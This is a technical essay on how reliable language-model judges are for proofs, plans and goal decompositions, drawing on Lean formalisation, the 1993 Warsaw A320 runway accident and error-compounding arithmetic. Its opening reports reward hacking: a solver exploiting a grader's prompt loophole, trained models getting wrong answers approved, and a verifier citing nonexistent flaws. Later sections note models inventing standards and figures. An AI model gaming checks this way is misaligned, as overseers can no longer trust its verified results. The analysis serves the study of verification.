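When Dang and colleagues ran the pipeline again, an incomplete proof about functions passed five checks in a row. The solver's answer claimed to show what any one-to-one solution must look like, but it did not rule out solutions that are not one-to-one. The grader approved the proof without this necessary subgoal, even though the answer named the missing step and included the sentence "I have not found a complete solution". Dang and colleagues blame a loophole in the grader's prompt, which the solver had learned to exploit over the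 rounds of revision.

Training can have the same effect as revision. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that models trained on school mathematics, with a language model's approval as the reward, easily learned to get wrong answers approved. These answers were ordinary wrong solutions of a kind the judge tended to miss, with no trick phrases or hidden instructions.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) tried to train both a proof-writing model and a verifier to avoid errors in marking proofs. They found that a model asked to write a proof and mark it in one go tended to call the proof correct, even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. The verifier could also earn full reward in training by giving a flawed proof the right score while citing flaws that didn't exist, so they added a second check on whether the reported flaws were real.

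They then rewarded the writer partly for honest self-marking. If the proof gets a score R_Y and the self-assessment a score R_Z, the reward is

R = 0.76 R_Y + 0.24 R_Z

A worthless proof earns up to 0.24 if the model correctly marks it as worthless, and nothing if the model presents it as perfect. Only a correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. With heavy computation, including 64 checks on each candidate proof, the system fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates. Experts, not the model, marked the final proofs, but these contest scores don't measure how often the verifier accepts flawed proofs.

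Proofs from the strongest models pose a related problem, because the remaining errors are the ones the model's own checks missed. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that a model-based checker called OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven research preprints from OpenAI. OpenAI's internal review had missed all of these mistakes, which outside experts confirmed, although the main conclusions survived revision. In another case, GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof of a conjecture in algebra and repaired it after OSVerify found a major error. Three further reviews by OpenAI's models found nothing, but OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof. Using a different checker may therefore help more than repeating the check with the same one.

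### What unanimous approval costs

The obvious defence is to run many checks and accept a proof only if all of them pass. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) measures the drawback of this rule. Its system, built on NVIDIA's Nemotron models, scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Two versions of the model judged each proof eight times, and the researchers compared acceptance thresholds on 300 proofs.

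| Approvals required | Flawed proofs accepted (%) | Sound proofs rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 16 | 1.1 | 81.3 |
| 14 of 16 | 17.0 | 59.4 |
| 12 of 16 | 25.4 | 30.9 |

Requiring unanimity nearly eliminated false acceptances, but it also meant rejecting four out of five sound proofs. These rejections were tolerable because the system, like the question-answering program TreeWise, had many other candidates to try.

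The 1.1% is also less certain than it looks, because the researchers used GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 to decide which proofs were sound, and all three missed many flawed proofs in the test by Kong and colleagues. The researchers took the lowest of the three scores, so a flawed proof counted as sound only if all three models missed the flaw.

Repeated checks also can't catch a mistake that every judge makes. One of the 25 proofs that the unanimous panel accepted was worthless, because an explicit counterexample refutes its answer. It received full marks in all 16 judgements, and in eight more from a third version of the model.

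Requiring unanimity raised false rejections less in the experiments by Kong and colleagues, who trained a small model on expert marks and accepted a proof only if the model approved it eight times out of eight. The requirement cut false acceptances from 23% to 15% and raised false rejections by only two percentage points, to 20.6%. On the same 94 proofs, GPT-5.5 accepted 20% of the flawed ones and rejected 36.8% of the sound ones.

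The most encouraging result comes from *QED* (2026), a system for open research problems. Its GPT-5.5 verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and specialists in the relevant fields accepted all 17. The sample is small, and a judge whose approvals were wrong 16% of the time would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of getting all 17 right. The figures also don't show how many of the 197 rejected candidates were sound. But they suggest that a strict judge's approval can be strong evidence that a proof is correct, even in research mathematics.

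### Errors in proofs that people had accepted

Human readers make the same kinds of mistake, and formalisation has begun to reveal how many. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and its proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by some 100 mathematicians. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), from the company Axiom Math, describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to translate the proof into Lean. The translation is 43.1 million lines long.

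Most of the problems Axiom found in the published work were minor, such as typing errors, mistakes in tables and dropped hypotheses, but Axiom called 34 of the problems noteworthy. The largest concerned a key step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they found a fault in a published argument for the theorem and used another route. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true even though the proof was wrong.

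So generations of specialists were right about the conclusion but wrong about one of the arguments for it. People who know a subject well often believe a result for several reasons, and a gap in one argument doesn't trouble them because they can see how to fill it. The gap did no lasting harm to the theorem. A gap in a decomposition is more likely to do harm, because an agent carries out the subgoals as written and won't necessarily do what a knowledgeable reader had in mind. A dropped hypothesis, one of the minor errors on Axiom's list, is the mathematical counterpart of a missing domain assumption.

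### What Lean leaves to judgement

Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement. Someone still has to decide whether the formal statement is the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post from a project that teaches mathematicians to use Lean, gives a two-line example. Fermat's Last Theorem holds that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A natural way to write this in Lean is

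∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

which Lean reads without complaint. But ℕ in Lean includes zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

A false statement like this one has no proof, but a wrong statement that is easier to prove than the right one is a worse problem. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) mentions a project in which 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed through a shortcut in a definition rather than a real proof. Lean code can also prove less than the paper it accompanies. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. Xena reports that in about 38 of those cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" might well assume so.

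Checking the statement is usually much less work than checking the proof. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) examines ten results that one laboratory published in August 2026. The proofs take up 20.6 megabytes, about 379 times as much as the 55.6 kilobytes of statements that people need to read. But those statements introduce 218 new definitions, any of which could be wrong.

The definitions alone for the classification of finite simple groups run to about 5,600 lines. Xena reports never having met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups, and presents the existence of the proof as the best evidence that these definitions are right. This makes sense, since the theorem is that a list of groups is complete, and a wrong entry would probably make the theorem false.

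Human reviewers of formal statements also make mistakes. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested translation into Lean on 227 statements from textbooks. It reports that a majority of the human reviewers approved at least three translations that Lean itself could show to be unfaithful.

### From theorems to goals in the world

Checking a decomposition before achieving its parts also works for any other goal that someone can state formally. For example, the trip with a budget of £300 can be split into a flight under £180 and a hotel under £120. Lean cannot derive the goal from these two limits alone, because nothing connects them to the total cost. If a further line states that the total is the flight plus the hotel, the goal follows, and Lean can confirm this before anyone books anything.

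Lean therefore requires whoever writes the decomposition to state the assumption, whereas a model reading the same list in English could accept it without noticing. But Lean cannot check whether the assumption is true, and a baggage fee would make it false. This problem hardly arises in pure mathematics, because the assumptions are axioms that mathematicians have agreed to start from.

Definitions are also harder to settle outside mathematics. Mathematicians agree on what a prime number is, and Lean's main library contains a definition that many experts have checked. No such library exists for "a suitable meeting room" or "a safe train", so each project has to write its own definitions and persuade the people affected that the definitions are right.

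Subgoals in the world also differ from lemmas in how people know they hold. Lean checks both the sketch and the proof of each lemma, and a proved lemma stays proved. An agent may report that it has booked a room when the booking failed, or someone may cancel a successful booking the next day.

The error rates of model judges carry over less directly to task lists. A written proof contains nearly everything its marker needs, whereas the judge of a task list may have to notice a fact about the world that nobody wrote down. But most task lists are shorter than a doctoral exam proof and concern more familiar things. The tendency to fill in a missing step without noticing it was missing seems the most likely to carry over, because models can fill such gaps more easily when the task is familiar.

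## A formally correct decomposition that failed: the Warsaw landing

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. Two people died. Van Lamsweerde uses a simplified version of the accident to show engineers how to find the circumstances in which a goal fails. It also shows that a decomposition can meet every formal condition and still fail if one of its domain assumptions is false.

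### From the runway to the wheel sensor

After landing, pilots use reverse thrust, which directs engine thrust forwards to slow the aircraft. The goal is that whenever the aircraft is moving on the runway, reverse thrust is available at the next moment. With ○ for "at the next moment", this becomes

MovingOnRunway ⇒ ○ ReverseThrustEnabled

The software can't observe directly whether the aircraft is moving on the runway, but it can read a sensor on the wheels. Van Lamsweerde therefore derives the goal from three statements:

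- MovingOnRunway ⇔ WheelsTurning (an assumption about the world)
- WheelsTurning ⇔ SensorReadsTurning (an expectation of the sensor)
- SensorReadsTurning ⇒ ○ ReverseThrustEnabled (a requirement on the software)

Whenever the aircraft is moving on the runway, its wheels are turning by the first statement, the sensor reads "turning" by the second, and reverse thrust is available a moment later by the third. The statements are consistent, since an ordinary dry landing makes all of them true. They are also minimal, because nothing else connects motion on the runway to reverse thrust, so removing any one of them breaks the proof.

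On a flooded runway, however, tyres can slide on a film of water without turning, which is called aquaplaning. The sensor then correctly reports that the wheels are not turning, and the software correctly keeps the reversers locked, so the goal fails even though every component meets its specification.

Van Lamsweerde finds this failure by obstacle analysis, a method that van Lamsweerde and Letier set out in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*. It starts by supposing that the assumption is false at some point:

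◇(MovingOnRunway ∧ ¬WheelsTurning)

The next step is to list what must be true for wheels to turn. They must be out, they must not be broken, and they must not be aquaplaning. The last of these is equivalent to

Aquaplaning ⇒ ¬WheelsTurning

so aquaplaning can replace "wheels not turning" in the first formula:

◇(MovingOnRunway ∧ Aquaplaning)

Any landing that satisfies this formula breaks the assumption. The engineer then has to ask whether such a landing can happen, and heavy rain is enough to cause one. The substitution is mechanical only for someone who already knows, or thinks to ask, what stops a wheel from turning.

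### What happened on the runway

The real aircraft did not quite work this way. The official account is the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994). It gives a separate condition for each of the three braking devices:

| Device | Condition for it to work |
|---|---|
| Engine reversers | shock absorbers compressed on both main landing gears |
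| Ground spoilers (wing panels that reduce lift) | shock absorbers compressed on both main gears, or wheel speed above 72 knots on both |
| Wheel brakes, in normal mode | wheel speed on both main gears above 80% of a computed reference speed |

Wheel rotation therefore mattered for the brakes and could have released the spoilers, but it had no effect on the reversers. The reversers depended on weight, because each shock absorber needed a load of at least 6,300 kg to compress.

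The crew had increased their approach speed after warnings of sudden wind changes, and they banked the aircraft to the right to counter a crosswind. The right main gear touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The left gear touched down nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. Until then the reversers and spoilers stayed locked, and the crew could not override the lock. The brakes took effect about four seconds after the left gear touched down, and the aircraft left the runway at 72 knots.

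Leyman (1996) estimates in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* that at 149 knots, roughly the speed when the nose wheel touched down, the wings were still carrying 49.5 tonnes, which left 9.3 tonnes on the landing gear. Compressing both main shock absorbers takes at least 12.6 tonnes. Leyman calculates that the lock would have held for about four seconds even with the wings level.

So the assumption that failed for the reversers was that an aircraft rolling along a runway compresses both shock absorbers. Van Lamsweerde suggests repairing the simplified example by sensing the aircraft's weight instead of its wheels, but according to the Commission, the reversers already worked that way. The repair replaces the assumption about wheels with one about weight, which needs its own obstacle analysis.

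Leyman describes different logic, in which one main wheel on the ground and turning fast enough could also release the reversers, and says aquaplaning kept the wheels too slow. If this is right, van Lamsweerde's example is closer to the truth. But Leyman worked from the official report and says the analysis does not question the report's findings, so the Commission's description is safer to follow.

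The false assumption was also only part of what went wrong. The Commission gives the crew's decisions as the cause and adds that the aircraft's design and gaps in its manual affected what they did. Leyman estimated that the aircraft would have stopped in 2,745 metres if its braking logic had needed only one main gear and the nose gear, and in 2,700 metres if the crew had kept to the airline's own limit on approach speed. Either change alone might have been just enough to keep it on the runway.

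### Three ways to check the logic

Van Lamsweerde describes three ways to check that subgoals guarantee a goal. The most thorough is to use a theorem prover for temporal logic, such as STeP. A successful proof covers every possible history. But an expert has to guide the prover, and a failed attempt gives no real clue about what is wrong.

With patterns, an expert proves a general decomposition once, using letters in place of particular conditions, and engineers on many projects reuse the proof by substituting their own conditions. The eleven-line derivation for the train is a proof of this kind. If a draft matches a pattern except for one subgoal, the engineer also learns which subgoal is missing. The catalogue only helps if it contains a pattern that fits.

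The wheel-sensor decomposition also follows a pattern. The pattern replaces a condition that the software can't observe with one that it can, and adds a subgoal requiring the two always to agree. The subgoals then entail the goal for any two conditions, including two that don't agree in reality. The pattern does at least state the claim of agreement explicitly, so someone can question it.

The third method is a bounded search for a counterexample, which is how FAUST found the train that rolls back. It uses a SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to make a logical formula true. The engineer has to choose particular objects, such as two trains and three blocks, and a maximum length for the history. The search needs much less expertise than a theorem prover, and when it finds an error, it produces a concrete counterexample. Finding nothing doesn't prove that the decomposition is correct,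 because the search covers only the chosen objects and lengths. For example, a search limited to ten steps will miss a failure that takes eleven.

None of these methods would have found the problem with the wheels, because they all take the domain assumptions as given. A search that assumes "MovingOnRunway ⇔ WheelsTurning" considers only histories in which aircraft moving on the runway have turning wheels, so it can't return a landing like the one in the example.

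SysML/KAOS, an extension of KAOS, breaks the check into proof obligations, which are formulas that someone must prove before relying on a refinement step. Each goal becomes an event with a guard, which must hold before the event can happen, and a postcondition, which holds afterwards. Tueno Fotso, Frappier and colleagues (2018), in *SysML/KAOS Domain Models and B System Specifications*, give three obligations for a goal G that requires both G₁ and G₂:

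- Guard(G₁) ⇒ Guard(G)
- Guard(G₂) ⇒ Guard(G)
- Post(G₁) ∧ Post(G₂) ⇒ Post(G)

The third obligation expresses sufficiency. The other two ensure that neither subgoal can start in a situation where the parent goal could not.

Tueno Fotso and colleagues also use an aircraft's landing gear as their example. To extend the gear, someone must put a handle down and three landing sets must extend. Proving the third obligation requires a statement connecting the sets to the gear as a whole. They provide the statement that if any set is retracted, the gear is retracted. This isn't enough, because it allows the gear to count as retracted while all its sets are extended. The proof also needs the statement that the gear is extended when all three sets are.

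### A model that plans the steps and tools that check them

These obligations build on Event-B, a formal method in which engineers start with an abstract model of a system and add detail in steps, proving at each one that earlier results still hold. In *Event-B Agent*, GPT-5 sorts the English requirements into those for the first model and those to add later. It also proposes statements that link each model to the next. A model checker then searches for violations within set limits, and provers try to show that the obligations hold in all cases. If they fail, GPT-5 changes the model, the proof or both.

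One of the systems finds the smallest value in a list. The first model requires only that the program has the smallest value when it stops. The second adds a scan through the list and a linking statement that the current candidate is the smallest value scanned so far. The provers can use that statement to show that the scan meets the first model's requirement.

The experimenters tested 27 systems, with an average of 182 obligations each. For comparison, they adapted PAT-Agent, an earlier system that corrects its models using only a model checker. All figures in the table below are percentages.

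| Method | Obligations proved | Requirements covered | Requirements fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with automatic provers | 89.2 | 92.5 | 69.0 |
| PAT-Agent | 95.6 | 92.1 | 75.8 |
| Event-B Agent | 97.9 | 97.1 | 93.8 |

A requirement counts as covered if it appears in the model without errors, and as fulfilled if the provers also proved its obligations. The whole process took an average of 74 minutes per system.

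Sufficiency depends most on the proof obligations that link one model to the next. Event-B Agent proved 92.6% of these overall, but only 82.1% of those in the nine most complex systems. Without guidance on how to repair failed proofs, it proved only 46.5% of those in the complex systems. The fulfilment score is based on the assumption that later models still meet the earlier requirements. If a link is unproved, this may still be true, but it isn't guaranteed.

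A formal model can pass a check and still be useless, as PAT-Agent's attempt at the smallest-value program shows. The program could stop only if the smallest value was 3. The model checker found no fault because the program behaved correctly in that one case.

Event-B Agent has a subtler weakness. Of the changes that helped to complete a proof, 19% altered the model and the proof together, for example by adding an axiom and then using it. The axiom may be a harmless fact about numbers, but it may also be a domain assumption such as "a moving aircraft has turning wheels", which a prover will accept just as readily. The tools check that the axioms don't contradict each other, but not that they are true.

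GPT-5 also labels which formula represents which requirement. A requirement therefore counts as "fulfilled" when the provers have proved the formula GPT-5 assigned to it, even if that formula doesn't express the requirement correctly.

### What remains open after the proof

The Warsaw example has a second gap, in the goal itself. Software that made reverse thrust available all the time, even in flight, would satisfy the formula. The reversers have a lock because reverse thrust in the air can bring an aircraft down, so the full goal must also require that reverse thrust be available only when the aircraft is on the ground. The two requirements are in tension, since a stricter lock is safer in the air but slower to release after landing. Van Lamsweerde warns that the formula is a simplification, but a prover given only the formula could not detect the omission.

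Other goals, such as a comfortable landing, are too vague to give to a prover. Van Lamsweerde calls them softgoals. No clear line separates meeting a softgoal from failing it, so engineers use softgoals to compare designs. Someone could replace "comfortable" with a limit on the jolt at touchdown and prove that a design stays within it, but choosing the right limit would still require a judgement about passengers' comfort. A softgoal can also conflict with a firm goal. At Warsaw the aircraft touched down very lightly, which helped keep the shock absorbers from compressing.

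### Can a language model find the missing assumption?

A prover can't account for aquaplaning, or a landing on one wheel, until someone thinks of it. Language models might be good at thinking of such cases, since their training text describes a huge range of failures. Researchers have tested models on several versions of this task, and the results are encouraging but hard to interpret.

*HiddenLens* (Singh, Suman and Patidar, 2026) tested whether Llama 3.3 70B could find hidden assumptions in software requirements. When the prompt included worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, 81% of the model's suggestions matched an assumption on a reference list, and the model found 78% of the assumptions on that list. With a plain prompt, these figures were 63% and 61%.

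Singh and colleagues call the reference list manually annotated, but they describe a program that sends each requirement to a language model and saves the assumptions it returns. If they made the list this way, the scores largely measure how closely two models agree.

Most of their published examples also do little more than make a vague word specific. "Quickly", for instance, becomes a response within 200 milliseconds with 1,000 users. The requirement gives no reason to prefer 200 milliseconds to 500, and the system sensibly offers an analyst several values. The assumption that a moving aircraft has turning wheels contains no vague word, so success on this test may not carry over to it.

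Objections to safety arguments, which safety engineers call defeaters, are closer to what was needed at Warsaw. *CoDefeater* (2024) found that even GPT-3.5 could identify some defeaters in two real cases without seeing examples. In a larger collection, a model wrote 171 objections to the safety cases for a car's cruise control and for the Large Hadron Collider's protection system. According to one, the collider relies entirely on a single monitoring system to detect stray beams, and the argument assumes that this system always gives timely warnings. The assumption about the wheel sensor was of the same type.

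*Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) analysed how two experts had rated these objections. Each expert judged the stated reason specific and reasonable in 67% to 73% of cases, but they often disagreed about which ones. Their agreement was barely better than chance for the collider and no better than chance for the cruise control. The published totals imply that only about half of the objections received the top rating from both experts.

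These ratings measure how reasonable an objection sounds, not whether it exposes a real flaw or how many real flaws the model missed. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) describes model-based methods as promising but limited in coverage and dependent on human judgement.

Newer models may cover more. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built a tool that uses language models to carry out hazard analysis, and had it analyse its own design. They counted how many of 29 safety principles for such tools appeared in the results. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together recovered 26, and a weaker pair recovered 15. The test was generous, because the models' instructions contained the principles and a program scored the results by counting matching phrases, but the weaker pair still missed almost half.

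The same tool helps guard against omissions. For every action a controller can take, it creates a blank for each of four ways the action could be unsafe, and the model must fill in the blank or explain why it doesn't apply. A blank for "reverse thrust not available when needed" would at least have raised the question that mattered at Warsaw. But a model also writes the list of controllers and actions, and the tool creates no blanks for anything missing from that list.

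Tetteh and colleagues report that language models used for safety analysis also cite standards that don't apply or don't exist, and write constraints too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe". *Trust at Your Own Peril* (2025) describes models that were supposed to outline a system's operating environment and gave exact temperature limits that no standard or engineering analysis supported. Invented figures are probably more dangerous than false citations, because they look as though someone has measured them.

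A model does more harm by inventing a domain assumption that nobody checks than by wrongly suggesting that something could defeat the goal. An engineer loses some time ruling out the wrong suggestion, but the invented assumption becomes a premise that the prover will use to approve decompositions that should fail.

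## What the cases share and how errors add up

The error rates reported so far range from under 1% to over 95%. Some of this variation comes from differences between the judges, which span about three years of rapid progress. The rest depends on the task, and four of its features are worth comparing: whether anyone has written down the rules, whether the judge can work through the item step by step, whether people agree on the right answer, and whether the judge also wrote the item.

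| Judge and task | Rules written down | Steps to follow | People agree | Judge wrote it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, its own Blocksworld plans | yes | yes | yes | yes | 2023 loop: accepted 38 of 45 flawed final plans (84%), rejected 1 of 55 sound; later test outside the loop: accepted 17 of 45 flawed (38%), rejected 2 of 55 sound |
| GPT-4, graph colouring | yes | yes | yes | some | accepted 6.5% of flawed, rejected 96% of sound |
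| Gemini 1.5 Pro, Blocksworld, action by action | yes | yes | yes | yes | accepted at most 21% of flawed first plans, rarely rejected sound ones |
| GPT-5, puzzle plans | yes | yes | yes | no | accepted 0.5% of flawed, rejected 0.35% of sound |
| GPT-4, science arguments | a checklist, but not the facts | no | 79% before discussion | some | accepted 27% of flawed, rejected 10% of sound |
| GPT-4o, links in goal models | four rules about links | no | only after agreeing the rules | yes | drew 30% of wrong links, missed 26% of right ones |
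| o4-mini, household plans | no | partly | partly | no | missed 20% of faults |
| GPT-5.5, university proofs | mostly | partly | mostly | usually not | accepted 27% of flawed, rejected 21% of sound |
| Olympiad proofs, revised until the grader approved | mostly | partly | mostly | yes | probably at least 21 of 28 approvals mistaken |
| Wheel-sensor decomposition (Warsaw), formal proof | yes, but one was false | yes | yes, on the logic | no model involved | valid proof, failed goal |

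GPT-4, Gemini and GPT-5 all had complete rules when they judged puzzle plans, but their false acceptance rates differ greatly. Written rules and checkable steps make a low error rate possible, but the judge has to follow them.

Newer models have also improved on tasks with looser rules. *AI-assisted Script Management for Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (2026) reused Sharfuddin and Breaux's goal-modelling method with GPT-5.4-mini in place of GPT-4o. One researcher checked 15 of the resulting goal models and found 82% of the refinements accurate. If that is the share of drawn links that were correct, the comparable figure for GPT-4o is 227 of 300, or 76%. Neither figure measures whether the subgoals under a parent goal are sufficient to achieve it.

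### What goes with each kind of error

In the table, false rejection is highest where the judge misapplied simple rules. GPT-4 reported nonexistent links when checking graph colourings, and it rejected nearly every sound Blocksworld plan when the names were misleading. The other common cause is an unsettled standard. In nearly all of its false rejections of proofs, GPT-5.5 objected to missing details that experts were happy to leave out.

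False acceptance tends to be more common when the rules are unwritten, because a judge can fill in a missing assumption without identifying it as missing. It also tends to be more common when the judge wrote the item itself or when someone has revised the item to get the judge to accept it. But the rows in the table also differ in model, prompt and difficulty, so we can't use them to isolate the effect of any one feature.

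*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a more controlled comparison. Fifteen models, mostly small or medium-sized with published weights, each judged solutions written by all fifteen. The problems covered mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language, and all had known answers.

Harder problems raised false rejection but had no consistent effect on false acceptance. Judges often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, so a judge that got the problem wrong would reject a correct solution. This kind of mistake appeared in 39% of false rejections in the hard group.

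Judges were more likely to accept a wrong solution when a stronger model had written it. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the more capable Qwen3-32B. Weak models tend to contradict themselves or make obvious slips, while a strong model often makes a mistake early and then reasons consistently from it. So a better planner should produce fewer flawed decompositions, but the judge will probably miss a larger share of them.

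### Is checking easier than generating?

People who let a model judge its own work often appeal to a general argument:

1. Checking an answer takes less computation than finding one.
2. A language model is more accurate at tasks that take less computation.
3. So a model that often writes flawed answers can still recognise them.

The claim about computation is right for plans. A program can validate a plan in a single pass, in time proportional to the plan's length, if each action affects a limited number of facts. Deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete in general, which means it is among the hardest problems that a program can solve with memory that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. Every known method for these problems can take exponential time in bad cases. Blocksworld is an exception, because a planner can always put all the blocks on the table and then build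 the required towers. Only finding the shortest plan is hard in Blocksworld.

The claim fails for a set of subgoals, because the judge has to consider every history in which the subgoals hold, and nobody has listed those histories. In linear temporal logic, the language of the railway example, deciding whether the subgoals entail the goal is PSPACE-complete, so in the worst case it is as hard as finding a plan. First-order logic adds phrases such as "for every train" and "there is a signal", and Church and Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide entailment there in all cases. Given enough time and memory, a theorem prover will find a proof if one exists, but it may run forever if the subgoals don't entail the goal.

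These are worst cases, and a program can quickly check a decomposition as small as the railway's. Checking also becomes easy if the writer supplies a derivation along with the subgoals, such as the eleven lines for the train or a proof in Lean. So the argument works for decompositions that come with a proof, but agents usually provide only the subgoals.

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that producing a correct answer can be easier than checking one when many answers are correct. For example, writing down two networks with different structures is easy, but nobody knows a fast method for checking whether any two given networks differ in structure. (The paper calls this check NP-hard, which nobody has proved.) Most goals likewise have many sufficient decompositions. A careful writer can stick to patterns with known proofs, while a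 judge has to assess whatever decomposition it is given.

*The Future of Facts* (2026) separates the computational sense of "checking is easier" from a factual one, in which recognising a name on a list is easier than recalling it. The factual sense is little help with a missing domain assumption. A judge may well recognise that "aquaplaning can stop the wheels turning" is true when shown that sentence, but it has to recall the fact when a decomposition omits aquaplaning.

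### Does a model's accuracy follow the difficulty of the task?

Stechly and colleagues object to the other half of the argument. They argue that computational complexity describes how much work a correct procedure needs, so it should be largely irrelevant to a model that retrieves something like answers it has seen before. Their graph-colouring result supports them, since comparing the colours at the two ends of each link is a very simple check.

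*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) argues that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can check a long logical deduction, whereas generating one is substantially more demanding. This theoretical result does not remove the objection, because it implies only that a suitable network could exist, not that training has produced one.

The experimental evidence since then is mixed. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems. It measured a judge's benefit as the share of accepted answers that were right minus the share of all proposed answers that were right. Judges helped most with Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics, and less with questions that depend on specialist or general knowledge, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it. So the structure of a task does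 affect a model's accuracy, contrary to the strongest form of the objection. But when models judged their own answers, the benefit was small on every kind of task.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) provides only weak evidence that checking steps is easier than writing them. Three leading models wrote solutions to difficult mathematics problems and then judged their own steps. The share of steps they judged correctly was consistently higher than the share they had written correctly, which the paper takes as a sign that checking is easier. But a judge that approved every step would score exactly the share of steps written correctly, so the result shows only that the models judged better than that.

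The most favourable evidence comes from work on plans, for which an easy check exists. Bohnet and colleagues got much better verdicts from models when the prompt spelled out the checking procedure for each action. Without such instructions, the judges studied by Zhou and colleagues often solved the problem again, which makes checking no easier than generating.

### A tree of decompositions

Agents usually split a goal into subgoals and then split the subgoals. If each split has three parts, ten decompositions leave 21 tasks that aren't split further, and a hundred leave 201. When every decomposition is sufficient, completing all these tasks guarantees the original goal. One insufficient decomposition removes the guarantee, although the agent may still achieve the goal by luck.

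If each accepted decomposition is sound with probability p, independently of the others, then all m decompositions in a tree are sound with probability pᵐ.

In the 2023 experiment by Valmeekam and colleagues, 55% of GPT-4's final plans were valid. If each decomposition is sound with probability p = 0.55, independently of the others, ten are all sound 0.25% of the time. Counting only the plans that GPT-4 accepted raises p to 0.587 and the result to 0.5%. Ramani and colleagues measured a precision of 99.65% for GPT-5's direct verdicts. At p = 0.9965, ten decompositions are all sound 96.6% of the time, and a hundred are all sound 70.4% of the time. For a hundred to all be sound 95% of the time, p would have to be about 0.9995.

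Both precision figures come from plans for puzzles, and no one has published a comparable figure for trees of subgoals. The calculation shows how demanding large trees are, but it is not a forecast of any agent's performance.

If p is high, independence matters less here than one might expect. However the errors depend on each other, the chance that all m decompositions are sound is between 1 − m(1 − p) and p. For a hundred decompositions at p = 0.9965, that is between 65% and 99.65%. Errors that cluster in the same trees raise this chance because they leave other trees untouched. The agent then fails badly on some goals and does well on the rest.

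### Why p is not a property of the judge

The probability p depends on what the judge receives. Let s be the share of proposed decompositions that are sound, r the judge's rate of false rejection and a its rate of false acceptance. Then

p = s(1 − r) / [s(1 − r) + (1 − s)a]

The judge's contribution is easier to see in odds. The odds that a proposal is sound start at s to 1 − s, and the judge's acceptance multiplies them by (1 − r)/a. The table applies this to four judges, and its last four columns give p for different shares of sound proposals. The 27% column matches the share of model-written arguments that met the standard set by Weir and colleagues.

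| Judge | Odds multiplied by | 10% sound | 27% sound | 50% sound | 90% sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, puzzle plans | about 200 | 96% | 98.7% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4, Blocksworld mix | 4.6 | 34% | 63% | 82% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5, university proofs | 3.0 | 25% | 52% | 75% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, university proofs | 1.6 | 15% | 36% | 61% | 93% |

The reassuring figures in the last column partly reflect that 90% of the proposals were sound before anyone judged them. If only one proposal in ten is sound, even GPT-5's rates don't make p high enough to be safe, because p is then 96% and a tree of ten is entirely sound only about 65% of the time.

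The table also assumes that a and r stay the same as proposals improve, but the results on strong writers contradict this. Qwen2.5-72B wrongly accepts 32% of a weak writer's unsound work and 83% of a strong writer's. If it accepts 90% of sound work from both, keeping only what it accepts raises the share of sound work from 50% to 74% for a weak writer who is right half the time, but only from 80% to 81% for a strong writer who is right 80% of the time.

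### Searching until the judge accepts

If an agent keeps proposing decompositions of a single goal until its judge accepts one, this does not lower p as long as the proposals are independent, because the first accepted proposal is as likely to be sound as any other accepted one. Retrying this way causes problems across many goals.

Suppose an agent has 50 easy goals and 50 hard ones. Half of its proposals for the easy goals are sound, as are 1% of its proposals for the hard goals. The judge accepts 80% of sound proposals and 20% of flawed ones.

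| | Accepted | Sound among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One proposal per goal | 35 | 20 | 58% |
| Search until acceptance | 100 | 42 | 42% |

When each goal gets only one proposal, the judge rejects most proposals for the hard goals, so the agent has no decomposition for those goals. With unlimited attempts, the judge eventually accepts a decomposition for every hard goal, but about 96% of these are flawed. The judge's error rates are the same in both rows. Lu, Teehan and colleagues state that accuracy under unlimited resampling converges to the judge's precision, but this example shows that it can be well below the precision measured on single attempts if some problems are much harder than others.

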